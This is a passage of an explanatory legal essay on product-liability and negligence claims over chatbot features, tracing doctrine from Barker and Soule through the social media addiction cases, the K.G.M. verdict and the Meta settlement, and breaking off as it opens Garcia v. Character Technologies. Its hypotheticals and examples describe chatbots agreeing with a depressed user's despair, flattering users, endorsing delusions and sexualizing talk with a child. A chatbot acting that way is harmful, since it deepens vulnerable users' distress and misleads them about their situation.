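# Design-defect claims over chatbot features: memory, warmth, unprompted messages and conversation length

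## What a design-defect claim must prove, and the defenses it meets

In a design-defect claim over chatbot features, a user or a user's family alleges that the way a company built its chatbot caused a death, an injury or psychological harm. The disputed features, which a company can add, change or remove, include persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones; persona warmth, meaning a friendly or intimate manner; unprompted messages, which the chatbot sends without the user writing first; and the lack of any cap, break or forced end to a conversation. The claims rest on products liability, the part of American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with dangerous goods. According to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a defense-side account by the law firm Arnold & Porter, plaintiffs took the theory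 from social media cases and now treat chatbots as consumer products.

Suppose a man in a depressive episode talks to a chatbot every night for a month, sometimes for five hours at a time. The chatbot agrees with him that nothing will improve, and he later harms himself. His lawyer could bring a content claim, arguing that those particular sentences caused the harm. The company will answer that the sentences are speech. The lawyer could instead bring a feature claim, arguing that the product's functions caused the harm. Its memory carried his despair into each new conversation, and nothing in the product ever interrupted a five-hour session. The injury and most of the evidence are the same for both claims, but in a feature claim the jury judges how the product functions, and some of the company's best defenses apply less well.

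### Strict liability, negligence and failure to warn

Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody can show that it was careless. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Some defects are accidents of production, such as the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect is a danger that the design builds into every unit. A chatbot with no conversation limit lacks one for every user, so lawsuits over chatbot features are mostly about design.

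To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. The last condition matters more for chatbots than for industrial machinery. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, gives the example of a chatbot that foreseeably talks to a child in a highly sexualized way and leaves the child in severe distress. The child has no claim under existing negligence doctrine because the duty of care covers purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, a limit that does not apply to death or bodily harm.

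A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the company told people. The plaintiff must show that the product carried a risk users would not have seen for themselves, that the company knew or should have known of it, and that an adequate warning would have changed what happened. A warning costs almost nothing to add, so a company can hardly call it impractical. Causation is the weak point, because many people click past warnings. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have eased this difficulty with a "heeding presumption", which lets a plaintiff reach the jury with fairly little evidence that anyone would have read the warning and acted on it.

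### The consumer-expectations and risk-utility tests

A plaintiff who pleads a design defect has to say what makes a design defective. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip, and a falling piece hit him after he jumped clear. The loader had no seat belt, roll bar or outriggers, the extending arms that steady a crane. The jury sided with the manufacturer, but the court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to look for a product that was "unreasonably dangerous". It replaced that phrase with two tests, and a plaintiff can prove a defect under either.

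Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when the product is used in a way the manufacturer intended or could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test (California courts write "risk-benefit"), a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and what users would lose by the change. The court also shifted the burden of proof, so that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. It reasoned that the manufacturer holds the technical knowledge.

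The same opinion distinguishes strict liability from negligence. In a strict liability case, jurors judge the product with hindsight, and a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. The two claims are less distinct in practice. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 California appeals ruling that a jury could not find that a vehicle's design was not defective and then find the manufacturer negligent for designing it.

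Plaintiffs have good reason to prefer the consumer-expectations test, because they need no expert to say what users expect, and the manufacturer may not answer with expert evidence about trade-offs. But in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the design, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. In *Soule*, a collision pushed a Camaro's front wheel back into the floor, and the driver broke her ankles. The court held that the jury should not have received the consumer-expectations instruction, because ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique crash. The driver kept her $1.65 million award because the error had not affected the result.

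A spring 2026 ruling makes the consumer-expectations route look even narrower for new technology. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a two-year-old climbed into a Model X whose key fob his mother had left inside. The car had no start button, so he was able to press the brake, shift into drive and drive into her. She dropped the risk-utility test before trial, relied on consumer expectations alone, and lost. The California Court of Appeal held that users had no commonly accepted assumptions about how a car should guard against that sort of misuse, and that this car was unusual anyway. An unexpected injury is not enough to prove a defect, because by that standard every product would be defective.

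Chatbots could fall on either side of this line. Most people would say without an expert's help that a chatbot should not encourage a child toward suicide, so a claim based on that behavior somewhat resembles the exploding car. Ordinary users' expectations are much less clear about how a memory system should work over several hundred conversations, or after how many hours a chat should stop. A plaintiff who sued over those functions in California on consumer expectations alone would risk the same failure as the claim against Tesla.

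### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the risk-utility test applies to a missing safeguard. A chatbot without break reminders contributes to three serious injuries a year, each with $1 million in damages, so the expected harm is $3 million a year. A reminder after each hour of continuous chat would cut that to one injury, preventing $2 million in harm. Users find the reminder irritating, and their lost convenience totals $1 million a year. Programming the reminder costs almost nothing.

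Leaving out the reminder spares users $1 million of irritation but exposes them to $2 million of additional harm, so the design fails. It would pass if the irritation exceeded $2 million, or if the reminder worked so poorly that more than $2 million of harm remained after the company added it.

| Version | Convenience lost | Harm avoided | Is the omission a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1 million | $3m − $1m = $2 million | Yes |
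| A far more intrusive reminder | $2.5 million | $3m − $1m = $2 million | No |
| A reminder most users dismiss | $1 million | $3m − $2.5m = $0.5 million | No |

The table leaves out the value of the chatbot as a whole because American courts compare a design with a safer version of itself. *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009) distinguishes this marginal analysis from an aggregate one, which weighs a whole category of product against its total harm. A company therefore cannot justify $3 million of harm by pointing to the $500 million of benefit its product gives users each year. Likewise, a family has to name a change to the design, and cannot win by persuading a jury that companion chatbots in general do more harm than good.

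### The reasonable alternative design

Aaron Twerski and James Henderson helped make that requirement explicit as the official drafters of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 treatise that summarizes American law and that state courts may adopt or ignore. Under its section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it leaves the product "not reasonably safe". A reasonable alternative design is a safer, practical version of the product that the maker could have sold instead. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* notes that consumer expectations no longer count as an independent test.

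The drafters modeled section 2(b) on Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. The invented example puts figures into that formula. Twerski and Henderson acknowledge that they kept the word "negligence" out of the rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. They also report that most courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale. In those states, a company that could not have known in its first year that long sessions were dangerous has a defense that it would not have under *Barker*, which judges a design in hindsight.

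Scholars disagree about how many states require proof of an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson describe it as the rule in the overwhelming majority. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that this "especially demanding" version of the risk-utility test has not spread widely, though most courts apply some form of the test. They may disagree partly because they count differently, since the Restatement (Third)'s drafters considered not just the wording of opinions but the proof that gets a case to a jury. Pennsylvania courts, for example, have declined to adopt the Restatement (Third) but draw on some of its principles.

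The choice of state matters most when the numbers are uncertain, as they will be in a real case. Suppose nobody can establish whether a break reminder would have prevented $2 million of harm or half a million. The company would lose in California, where it has the burden of proof, but on the same evidence the plaintiff would lose under section 2(b), which puts the burden on the plaintiff.

Claims about chatbot features are fairly well placed to meet the requirement of a reasonable alternative design. A company can switch memory off, and a timer is ordinary software. Warmth is harder, because a plaintiff has to describe a chatbot that is less warm where warmth is harmful but still worth using.

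### Proving that the feature caused the harm

Even in California, the burden shifts only after the plaintiff has proved causation, which is the weakest part of feature claims. The defect must be a "substantial factor" in the injury. In *Soule*, General Motors argued that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the design of the wheel assembly, and the court agreed that if jurors believed this, the defect was not a cause. A chatbot company will probably argue that the man in the opening example was already ill, and that he would have dismissed a reminder and gone on typing.

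So the plaintiff must show that the missing reminder made the difference, not just that the chatbot played a part in the injury. In the invented example, a reminder prevents two injuries out of three, so any one injury would more likely than not have been avoided. If a reminder instead prevented one injury in three and cost users only $500,000 in convenience, leaving it out would still be a defect, because it would prevent $1 million of harm for half that amount. But an injured user with only these statistics as evidence could show just a one-in-three chance that the reminder would have prevented the injury, which falls short of the usual civil standard. Every plaintiff could therefore lose even though the product was defective.

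Courts sometimes relax the rules on causation. Ramakrishnan describes an appeals decision by Judge Guido Calabresi that addresses acts that are negligent because they raise the risk of a certain kind of accident. If that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Courts also tend to be more lenient on causation when a plaintiff has strong proof of carelessness. The article applies this to a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after using a chatbot, where the evidence on causation might well be unclear. If courts do show leniency in such cases, internal documents about what a company knew will matter even under strict liability, where carelessness is in theory irrelevant.

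Claims over a suicide face an added difficulty because courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the death (an intervening or superseding cause). Many courts make an exception where the defendant's conduct brought on the mental state in which the person died, or where the defendant had a duty to guard against suicide. The principle behind the second exception also covers crimes by third parties. Ramakrishnan cites an older Restatement rule that a later criminal act does not relieve a defendant of liability when the likelihood of that act is what made the conduct negligent. A plaintiff could argue similarly that if a chatbot's missing safeguard is a defect because people in crisis may harm themselves without it, then self-harm is the risk that makes the product defective and can hardly count as a superseding cause.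 A company can reply that it made a general-purpose writing tool and took on no duty to prevent suicide, but this reply is weaker if it built the product to act as a companion.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The strict liability doctrine applies only to products. Courts have long excluded services, which Sharkey traces to a reluctance to hold doctors, architects or accountants strictly liable for their judgment. Software doesn't fit well within the traditional definition of a product, which is a physical article made by a manufacturing process. One common approach, borrowed from commercial law, treats mass-market programs as goods and custom-made ones as services. Under that approach, the public version of ChatGPT looks like a good, while a model that a developer has tuned on one law firm's files looks more like a service. Whether software is a product remains unsettled. In 2025, a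 Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product, and a federal trial court in Florida said the same of a chatbot when it declined to dismiss a case at the outset.

The older obstacle is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Readers who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms sued its publisher and lost. The court reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. Earlier cases had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them by likening a chart to a physical tool and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use one. Sharkey calls this hair-splitting, but courts have followed *Winter* for travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books. Pleading negligence does not avoid the problem, because the court also rejected that claim, citing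 "the gentle tug of the First Amendment".

*Winter* applies almost directly against a claim over what a chatbot says. A claim over a feature tries to avoid that ruling by targeting something other than the content. Nothing in the ruling would have protected the publisher if the encyclopedia's cover had cut a reader's hand, and a timer or a notification schedule resembles the cover more than the text.

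Sharkey argues that courts should ask whether the reasons for products liability apply to software, rather than whether software is tangible. Those reasons are mass production, widespread risk, and a company that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The essay argues that the doctrine has always expanded to cover new products, from the automobile to the exploding bottle. It also relies on the duties that a maker owes after a sale. A drug company must keep watching for side effects that its trials missed, and an AI developer would likewise have to keep monitoring how its model affects the public after testing and releasing it.

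Ramakrishnan is open to some of this but thinks the law should rely mainly on negligence. One reason is that products liability covers only what a business sells or distributes, and a model can do damage without being sold or distributed. Another is that training finds a model's dispositions by automated trial and error, so asking jurors for "an alternative design" may confuse them when the complaint is that the company tested too little or ignored its monitoring results. Negligence lets jurors consider design, testing and monitoring together. Ramakrishnan also proposes two changes to negligence law. The duty of care would expand to cover some emotional harm, and jurors could infer carelessness from flagrant behavior alone, such as a chatbot endorsing a user's plainly psychotic delusion.

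The objection is stronger against some feature claims than others. Engineers decide to build a memory system or leave out a timer, and it is natural to call those choices design. Ramakrishnan accepts that written instructions for a model to please its users could also count as design. It is harder to apply that label to a flattering manner that emerged in training without anyone asking for it, and negligence seems a better fit for that case.

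The two scholars disagree more sharply about information. Sharkey expects lawsuits to force companies to learn about their products' dangers and disclose them. Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits will discourage both, because a company that studies how its chatbot affects distressed users also creates evidence that plaintiffs can use. Sharkey's main example is pharmaceuticals, where a regulator already requires testing. Without such a regulator, Ramakrishnan's worry seems more convincing than Sharkey's expectation, and that worry is why the article ends by calling for direct regulation.

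### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 is the 1996 US law that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of others' content. The defense has three elements: the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information came from someone else. Congress wrote the law with defamation suits against message boards in mind. Dickinson (2025), in *Section 230*, shows how lower courts stretched it to cover nearly every kind of claim, including products liability, and to protect even companies that knew the material was unlawful. The Supreme Court had never interpreted the statute when Dickinson wrote. A claim over a chatbot feature contests the second element, since a duty to build a safer product need not be a duty to edit what anyone publishes. Plaintiffs can also contest the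 third by arguing that the company's own model composed the words.

A company can raise a First Amendment defense regardless of who wrote the words. The amendment limits government restrictions on speech, and it applies to lawsuits between private parties because a court's award of damages counts as such a restriction. A company will argue that making it pay for what its chatbot said punishes expression, and that its users have a right to receive that expression. The protection has exceptions, and courts generally give more leeway to rules that apply regardless of what the speech is about. Much therefore depends on whether a plaintiff can describe the defect without referring to the content of the conversation. A cutoff after five hours works the same way whether the user is discussing tax law or despair, but a demand that the chatbot stop agreeing with despairing users is very hard to state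 without mentioning what it said.

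## The social media cases that separated features from content

The speedometer in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the best-known defect that a lawyer can describe without mentioning anyone's words. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, decided the case. Later claims over addictive apps rely heavily on the court's reasoning.

### The speed filter

Snapchat, an app for sending photos and short videos, had a filter that printed the user's current speed over the picture. Many users believed the app would reward a picture taken above 100 miles per hour. Two boys died when a car going faster than that left the road, and one of them had the filter open. Their parents sued Snap, the app's maker, alleging that it knew users believed they would be rewarded. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit reversed.

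The parents alleged that Snap had breached a manufacturer's duty to take reasonable care that its product does not pose an unreasonable risk of harm. That duty differs from a publisher's job of reviewing material, editing it and deciding whether to run it. Snap could have met its duty as a manufacturer by removing the filter, without changing any photo or message on the app. The claim also did not depend on information from anyone else, because Snap had made the filter itself. Two of the three elements of a Section 230 defense were therefore missing.

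The court took its test from its earlier decision in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). An aspiring model was assaulted at a fake audition that two men had arranged through a networking website, and she alleged that the site's owner already knew of the scheme from an outside source. The owner could have warned her without removing or editing anything on the site, so Section 230 did not protect it. Under the test used in both cases, a claim does not treat a company as a publisher if the company could have met its duty without changing or removing its users' posts.

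Snap could fairly argue that nobody would have used the filter without somewhere to post the result. The court accepted that publishing is a but-for cause of nearly everything Snap does, meaning that almost nothing on the app would happen without it, but held that this was not enough for a Section 230 defense. Otherwise, Section 230 would have covered every function of every social network, since all of them exist to get people to post or look at posts.

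Lawyers sometimes overstate what *Lemmon* decided. The case was at an early stage, so no court had found that the filter was defective or that it caused the crash, and nobody had asked the Ninth Circuit whether an app counts as a product. The facts were also unusually favorable to the parents, because a filter that encourages speeding creates a danger on the road, while most harms that people attribute to social media or chatbots happen in the mind of someone who is reading or watching.

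### When the danger comes from another user

Plaintiffs have lost when the only way to fix the alleged defect was to control what other users posted or whom they met. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend created fake profiles of him that sent more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. He claimed that the app was defective because it lacked proper safeguards against impersonation and its location function led the strangers to him. In 2019 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that Section 230 barred the claim. The harm came from profiles that someone else wrote, and the missing safeguards were ways of policing those profiles.

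The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025). A 15-year-old boy joined the app by saying he was an adult, and men he met through it raped him. He argued that the app was defective because it matched children with adults. The court held that Grindr could meet a duty to prevent such matches only by controlling contact between its users, which is what a publisher does.

Courts have also resisted claims over recommendation algorithms. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered by a white supremacist at a Charleston church alleged that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had fed the killer increasingly extreme material. The Fourth Circuit held that ranking and arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. In July 2025 a New York appeals court ruled the same way, by three votes to two, in *Patterson v. Meta*, which families brought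 after a racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority added that if an algorithm's selections were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect those selections instead. That point matters more for chatbot companies because their own models compose the replies.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website can become partly responsible for what its users write, and lose Section 230 protection, if it shapes the harmful part. The site, which helped people find housemates, made users answer questions that allegedly invited illegal discrimination. Section 230 did not protect those questions, because the site had written them and required the answers. It did protect a blank box for additional comments, which the court called a neutral tool.

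### Two rulings a month apart

By 2023, hundreds of families had sued Meta (Facebook and Instagram), Google (YouTube), ByteDance (TikTok) and Snap. They alleged that the companies had designed their platforms to addict children, causing depression, eating disorders and self-harm. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles managed the California state cases, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland managed the federal ones. The companies asked both judges to dismiss all the claims. Both refused, but they divided the claims differently.

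Judge Kuhl ruled on October 13, 2023 that the platforms are not products. That ended the strict liability claims, along with the design and warning claims that the families had pleaded as product negligence. She reasoned that a platform is not tangible and does not resemble the tangible goods for which courts created the doctrine. She also doubted that either of California's tests for a design defect could work, since both assume a product that behaves in much the same way for everybody. People buy a lawn mower to cut grass, but a grandmother may use Facebook to see pictures of her grandchildren and a business may use it to find customers, and the site adapts to each of them. Jurors would therefore have no ordinary user's expectations to consult and no single benefit to weigh against the risk.

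The judge also objected that strict liability exists partly to help people injured by a product in ways its maker had not anticipated, whereas these families alleged that the companies had built the harmful features on purpose. She thought negligence, which concerns conduct, suited that allegation better.

Judge Kuhl's reasoning applies more strongly to a chatbot than to a social network. A chatbot writes a different answer for every user, and if it has persistent memory, its answers to different users diverge further with each conversation. A California judge who agreed with her would probably allow a chatbot plaintiff only a negligence claim.

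The families' ordinary negligence claim survived, as did a fraudulent concealment claim against Meta. California law presumes that everyone owes others reasonable care, and the judge saw no policy reason to exempt social media companies. Following *Lemmon*, she held that Section 230 did not bar the negligence claim, because the families alleged that continuous scrolling, autoplay and late-night notifications harm children regardless of what they are watching. She drew on *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, for the First Amendment question, and likened design features to a book's paper rather than its ideas.

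She also drew on a 1970 Supreme Court decision that let householders block sexually provocative mail, on the principle that a sender's rights stop at the boundary of the home. The comparison is a little strained, since a teenager can delete an app. She answered that the families alleged addiction had taken that choice away.

Under California procedure, a demurrer cannot remove part of a claim, so one valid allegation of negligence was enough to keep the whole claim alive, and the state judge did not need to decide which features Section 230 protected. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did decide that in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In her order of November 14, 2023, she criticized both sides for an "all or nothing" approach and went through the alleged defects one at a time, asking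 whether the company could fix each one without changing how it published other people's material.

| Alleged defect | Could the design claim proceed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Yes | The company can notify a parent without touching any post |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Yes | Users choose to see less, and the company can publish as much as before |
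| Accounts that are hard to delete | Yes | An easier exit changes nothing that the company publishes |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Yes | The altered picture can harm the child who made it even if nobody posts it |
| Poor channels for reporting child abuse material | Yes | The company can pass a report to the authorities |
| Notifications about the company's own awards | No | Section 230 does not apply, but the First Amendment protects the company's choice of when to speak |
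| Notifications about other users' posts | No | Alerting people to a post is part of publishing it |
| Feeds that never end, and autoplay | No | An endpoint would mean publishing less |
| Algorithms that maximize engagement | No | Choosing what to show, when and to whom is an editorial function |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | No | A profile is user content, and recommending it is publishing |
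| No default limits on session length | Unclear | The order gives two inconsistent answers |

Judge Gonzalez Rogers drew a fine distinction between voluntary and default time limits. A company that must impose a limit has to publish less, whereas one that lets a teenager set her own one-hour limit can still show her as much as it likes in that hour and show everyone else as much as before. The judge therefore held that Section 230 barred the claim over default limits and the claim that the platforms should shut children out during school hours or late at night. But later in the same order she listed default limits among the defects that had survived, and then held that they counted as product components because they resemble timers and alarms and apply whatever the user is watching.

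Chatbot plaintiffs who complain about missing conversation limits can cite the later passage. They can also answer the earlier passage, which relies on a social media feed being made up of other people's posts. If a company ends a chatbot session after two hours, it is mostly withholding its own model's output, and Section 230 does not obviously apply to that.

The result on notifications is less encouraging for plaintiffs. Snap sent trophies and other awards to frequent users, and the judge dismissed the claim over these messages even though Section 230 didn't protect them, since Snap had created them itself. She could think of no way to make Snap change the timing and frequency of its messages without making it change when and how much it spoke. An unprompted message from a chatbot resembles a Snapchat trophy more than an alert about a friend's photo, so a company that has lost the Section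 230 argument could still win on free-speech grounds.

In their most ambitious argument, the families objected to recommendation algorithms designed to hold a child's attention for as long as possible, not to any particular post. They alleged that TikTok's algorithm relies more on how long a user watches a video than on what the video is about. Judge Gonzalez Rogers answered that a publisher's motive does not change what it is doing. Otherwise, any website that makes money by keeping people interested would lose its protection.

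The claims over appearance filters survived partly because the companies defended the filters badly. They compared the filters to a magazine's computer-altered film stills, but the case they cited had protected the images, not the editing software. They did not argue that the filters expressed anything of their own, so the judge treated them as tools. A chatbot company can make a better argument for a warm persona, because the persona consists entirely of words.

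The US District Court for the Northern District of California let the failure-to-warn claims proceed for every alleged defect, including those that the families could not challenge as bad design. A company can warn parents that an endless feed may be addictive without shortening the feed. But the companies had barely argued the point and had raised the First Amendment against warnings only in their reply brief, so a better-prepared defendant might do better.

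The federal judge again considered each disputed function separately, rather than deciding whether a whole app is a product. She applied New York and Georgia law, which the families had chosen for these claims, and asked whether each function resembled something tangible. She compared parental controls to childproof medicine bottles and locks on television sets. A plaintiff in her court could therefore bring a product claim over a missing timer without proving that Instagram as a whole is a product, while a plaintiff in Los Angeles could not bring a product claim at all.

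### Infinite scroll and the evidence at summary judgment

The two judges also disagreed about infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user moves down the page. The Oakland judge ruled that Section 230 barred the claim. Judge Kuhl, in Los Angeles, let it go forward, and two years later she had to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial.

In *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025), a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. sued over harm she attributed to infinite scroll. Meta asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court for summary judgment, a decision without a trial because the evidence leaves a jury nothing to resolve. It argued that infinite scroll had merely led her to watch things, and that any harm came from what she watched. Judge Kuhl rejected the argument on November 5, 2025, reasoning that a feature can drive a user to keep consuming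 harmful content and still be a cause of harm in its own right. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, and Meta neither disputed that she had said so nor objected to the testimony. Whether the feature or the content had caused her injuries was therefore a disputed fact for the jury to decide.

Her own testimony is thin proof of a complicated causal claim. Few people can tell whether they stayed on an app because of how it scrolled or because of what it showed them. An expert witness supported K.G.M. with the opinion that features such as autoplay can cause the kinds of harm she described, and the judge agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex". But a plaintiff who is resisting summary judgment has to show only that reasonable jurors could disagree. The ruling moved the hardest question in feature claims, whether one can separate a feature from what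 it delivers, from the judge to the jury. (Scholars have objected to that separation itself.)

Meta also asked the judge to rule separately on 20 injuries, features and warnings. She refused because California allows summary adjudication only when it disposes of an entire claim. Meta could still tell the jury that content was to blame, but it could not have the weaker allegations about features struck out beforehand. An earlier order in July 2024 had identified some types of feature that plaintiffs could not sue over because of Section 230.

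The warning claim survived on more concrete evidence. K.G.M. had never read Instagram's terms of service, so Meta argued that another warning would have made no difference. Her expert answered that a useful warning would be large and prominently placed. Her mother gave the kind of testimony that many failure-to-warn cases lack. She said that she learned of the dangers from an episode of *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps, and that she would never have given her a phone had she known.

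### The K.G.M. verdict

K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the verdict, said she had used the platforms compulsively since she was six. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, she blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters for her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. Her lawyers showed jurors internal documents in which executives discussed the addictive effects of their products on children. The trial lasted about a month, and the jury deliberated for nine days.

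The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), both filed on March 25, 2026, contain the same seven questions, and the jury answered yes to all of them for both companies. Some press summaries misreport these findings. iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like*, for example, describes Meta as liable for failing to warn and Google as liable for its design.

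In answer to two questions about negligence, jurors found that each company was negligent in the "design or operation" of its platform and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. In answer to the other five, about warnings, they found that each company knew or should have known that its platform was dangerous, or likely to be, for a minor using it in a foreseeable way, and that users would not realize it. They also found that each company failed to warn users adequately, that a reasonable platform designer or operator would have done so, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm.

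So K.G.M. was a negligence verdict. Judge Kuhl had removed strict liability from the case in 2023, and neither form has a question about whether Instagram or YouTube is a product, whether it fell short of what users expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design existed. A lawyer therefore cannot accurately cite K.G.M. as a finding that Instagram is a defective product.

The forms also do not identify a feature. A juror who blamed autoplay and a juror who blamed late-night notifications would both have answered yes to the first question. This could cause difficulty on appeal, because a court that decided Section 230 protects one of those features could not tell whether the verdict depended on it.

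The jury, which was not unanimous, awarded $3 million in compensatory damages. Crowell & Moring put Meta's share at $2.1 million and YouTube's at $900,000. The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and it added $3 million in punitive damages. iDrop News reports that the same 70/30 split applied to the whole award, which would make the totals $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. The trial court later denied the companies' post-trial motions. Any appeal would go to the California Court of Appeal, which is not bound by the Ninth Circuit's reading of Section 230.

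The sum is too small to matter to either company. But K.G.M. was one of thousands of plaintiffs, and her case showed that most of a twelve-person jury could hear weeks of evidence about content and design and still blame a company for how it built or ran its platform.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The legal theories in the two cases have little in common, though commentators often mention the verdicts together. The New Mexico attorney general sued in December 2023 after an undercover investigation of child sex trafficking on Facebook and Instagram, and the jury found that Meta had broken consumer-protection law by misleading the public about its platforms' safety. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the award implies 75,000 violations. A deception claim like this depends on what the company said about its product, so the state did not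 have to prove that any feature was defective. A second phase was due to begin on May 4, 2026, with a judge alone deciding whether Meta had created a public nuisance.

### The Ninth Circuit and the settlement with the states

No federal appeals court has reviewed the feature-by-feature ruling from Oakland. Meta sought review before trial, after Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied much the same approach to claims by state attorneys general and school districts. Normally a company can appeal only once a case is over. Meta relied on an exception for rulings that conclusively settle an important question separate from the merits, when an appeal after judgment would come too late to correct them. If Section 230 gives a company the right not to face trial, the company loses that right by going to trial, even if it later wins.

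In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on August 10, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued, so an appeal after judgment protects the company well enough. The court also noted that the trial judge had been willing to revisit how Section 230 applied, and that deciding this meant examining the plaintiffs' factual allegations. It dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction without addressing whether the judge had sorted the features correctly. EFF, a digital rights group, calls the result absurd because the statute provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law.

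The decision gives plaintiffs considerable leverage. A company that loses a Section 230 motion in a federal court in the western states will now usually have to hand over internal documents and go to trial before an appeals court reviews the ruling, unless the trial judge allows an early appeal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had already refused to allow Meta an early appeal once. On the day of the decision, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026), the Ninth Circuit also denied Meta's request to stop the states' trial, which was due to start that week.

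Meta settled during the trial. On August 26, 2026, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced a proposed agreement between the company and a coalition of 51 attorneys general. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day, with payments of up to $17.2 billion over ten years. Other accounts round the total differently. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press, put it at up to $18 billion.

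Meta has six months to change its products. It must limit teenagers to two hours a day on its apps. Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms* reports that Meta must also lock them out overnight, from midnight to 6 a.m. for the first five years and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. for the next five. By default, teenagers will get no notifications during school hours and will not see a post's like or view counts. Parents can override these defaults and the overnight lockout. Meta must also run an age-verification system that outside testers check every year. Stocktonia, a local news site in California, reports that Meta will offer a non-personalized option.

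Several of these terms address alleged defects that families could not sue over under a 2023 ruling by Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She held that Section 230 barred their claims about overnight access and notifications of other users' posts, and her ruling may also have barred claims about default time limits. A settlement can include changes that a court might have refused to order after a trial, which is one reason lawyers may treat this one as a model for chatbots. It is not a precedent, however, because Meta agreed to the lockout and no court has held that an app without one is defective.

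Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) criticizes the agreement for leaving Meta's advertising business untouched. Meta earns nearly all its money by selling users' attention, including young people's, so on this view a design that holds attention is the business working as intended. The criticism identifies a weakness in feature claims. A court can order a company to remove a feature the plaintiff names, but the company still has a reason to build another that does the same job.

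The settlement covers only the states. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief against Meta in the Ninth Circuit, points out in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

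## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the first ruling on a chatbot

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company makes Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters. Its own model writes the characters' replies, whereas other users had written or filmed most of the disputed material in the social media cases. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims go forward. No US court had ruled on a case like this before, and commentators soon overstated what she had decided.

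### What Garcia alleged

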